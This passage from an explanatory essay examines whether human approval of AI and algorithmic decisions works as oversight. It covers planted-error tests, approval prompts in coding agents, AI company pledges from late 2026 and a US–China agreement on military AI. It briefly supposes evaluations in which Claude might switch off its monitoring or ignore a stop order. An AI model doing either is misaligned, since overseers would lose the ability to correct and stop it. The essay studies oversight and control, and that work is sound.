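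Weak approval catches some errors. Stopping one dangerous command in seven is a poor result for a main safeguard but useful as an addition to a better one. Giving people a small say may also lead them to use a safer tool. In forecasting, letting people adjust a forecast by two percentiles led them to use a more accurate model, though this is only suggestive evidence about safety. Even Green, who wants governments to stop relying on human oversight, rejects simply removing it and letting algorithms run alone.

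### Foothold or substitute

Whether a weak control helps on balance depends largely on whether it makes a better one more or less likely. Take the benefits officer with 300 cases a day, who catches 12 percent of the software's errors. Suppose that her office could build an automated check that would catch 80 percent, and that it would have a 50 percent chance of doing so if nobody signed the decisions. It would then catch 0.5 × 80 = 40 percent of errors on average. If she does sign them, and the check works equally well on the errors she misses, the average is:

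share caught = 12 + 0.8 × 88 × p = 12 + 70.4p

Here p is the chance that the office builds the check when it already has her signature. The two arrangements are equally good when p is about 0.4. If her signature makes the office feel safe enough to lower the chance from 50 percent to 30, it does more harm than good. If the chance stays at 50 percent, the office catches about 47 percent of errors, and it would catch more if her signature served as a foothold and raised the chance.

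Researchers could estimate this effect by comparing agencies that had to introduce human approval with similar agencies that didn't. If approval substitutes for other safeguards, the agencies required to add it should test their algorithms less or delay other safeguards. The comparison should also measure harm, because Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Green's documents can't settle the question because they record officials' promises, which don't show what the officials would have done without the requirement.

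Until someone makes that comparison, the best clue may be how an organisation responds when its reviewers miss something. Anthropic replaced most prompts with a stronger check after measuring how little its testers caught, while Detroit's police disciplined two officers and their chief defended the software. Another clue is whether reviewers have gained time, information and authority over the years or have only been given more cases.

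### The promises of late 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think people should. Meta's Alexandr Wang rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

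Promises like these could help people press for real oversight, because employees, customers and legislators can quote them later. But they could also take the place of binding rules by easing the pressure for them. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing over decisions feeds a public backlash. That fear gives companies a reason to sound reassuring whatever they intend.

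The statements by Wang and Altman don't name any decision that people must keep, so an outsider couldn't tell whether their companies had kept to those statements. Each company would need to list the decisions it reserves for people, say who can refuse, and publish how often those people refuse. Amodei's statement would require a public body with the power to stop a system and enough information to know when it should.

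Anthropic's claim about training is easier to test. Independent evaluators could give Claude opportunities to switch off its monitoring or ignore an order to stop, and report how often it did either. But even if a model never resists oversight, it may be that nobody is overseeing it. An outsider would need to know how many planted errors Anthropic's engineers catch in Claude's code to find out whether they are overseeing it. Anthropic knows how to run this kind of test because it has already run one on paid testers.

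Amodei has also said that society will want to hand some life-critical decisions to AI, though he expects people to stay in charge in many other cases even if they decide less well. One advantage of an open handover over nominal approval is that everyone knows no person is checking, so they can demand other safeguards.

The day after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", which is much narrower. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will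 work.

The agreement may be a first step toward binding rules. In 2024 the two countries had agreed only that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, so the new promise covers more. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that they have also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. But binding rules may not follow, because Trump opposed global AI regulation at the Shenzhen summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

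"Involved" is also a weak word. An officer is involved in a decision even if she has only 20 seconds to confirm the target and can see nothing but the AI's recommendation. To judge whether her control was real, an outsider would need to know which operations count as major, what she sees, how long she has and whether she can refuse without penalty. The two militaries are unlikely to show each other their software, but they could hold exercises in which some recommended strikes are deliberate mistakes, and share how many of those the officers refused. A government could still cheat by sending its best officers and giving them more time than they would have in a war.

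### Remedies

The most direct way to find out whether approval works is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment supports only part of this proposal, because it shows that planted errors can measure attention but not that they improve it. A fair measurement requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, so an employer would do better to pool a whole team's results than to judge one person. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes.

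Green would require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to show that people can oversee it. Agencies would test this oversight in a laboratory, first with ordinary people and then with the professionals who will use the algorithm, and submit the results for public approval. This would address substitution directly, because an agency could no longer offer a human reviewer as a safeguard without evidence that the reviewer helps.

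Green also wants agencies to track overrides after adoption. Publishing override rates would help outsiders, but the rates are easy to misread and fake. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding, which gives reviewers a reason to override it in a few cases at random. An agency should therefore also publish how many overrides turned out to be right and what share of planted errors its reviewers caught.

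There is better evidence for asking people to make fewer, larger decisions. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands, and loan officers who approved about three loans a day improved on their AI's decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a whole unit of work before showing the user all the changes together, and using automatic checks for anything that doesn't need judgement. But a large decision can hide a small, dangerous detail, especially if the reviewer trusts the plan and never looks at what the agent did.

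Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the AI, such as the loan officers' interviews with applicants. An easier method is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's answer. Green cites experiments in which this helped, but it didn't help the physicians who classified heart sounds, perhaps because an early opinion is unreliable when it rests on poor information. Reviewers should also learn what came of their corrections. In the study by Faas and colleagues, a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, but no change to the screen removed their doubt that the work mattered.

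Removing prompts that do nothing should leave users more attention for the ones that matter and stop giving them false assurance. Nobody seems to have tested whether people review the remaining prompts more carefully. Before removing a prompt, a company should use planted errors to check that it is useless, since even a weak prompt may stop something that no other safeguard would. It should also keep the log of what the agent does and a working way to stop it, so that users can still intervene.
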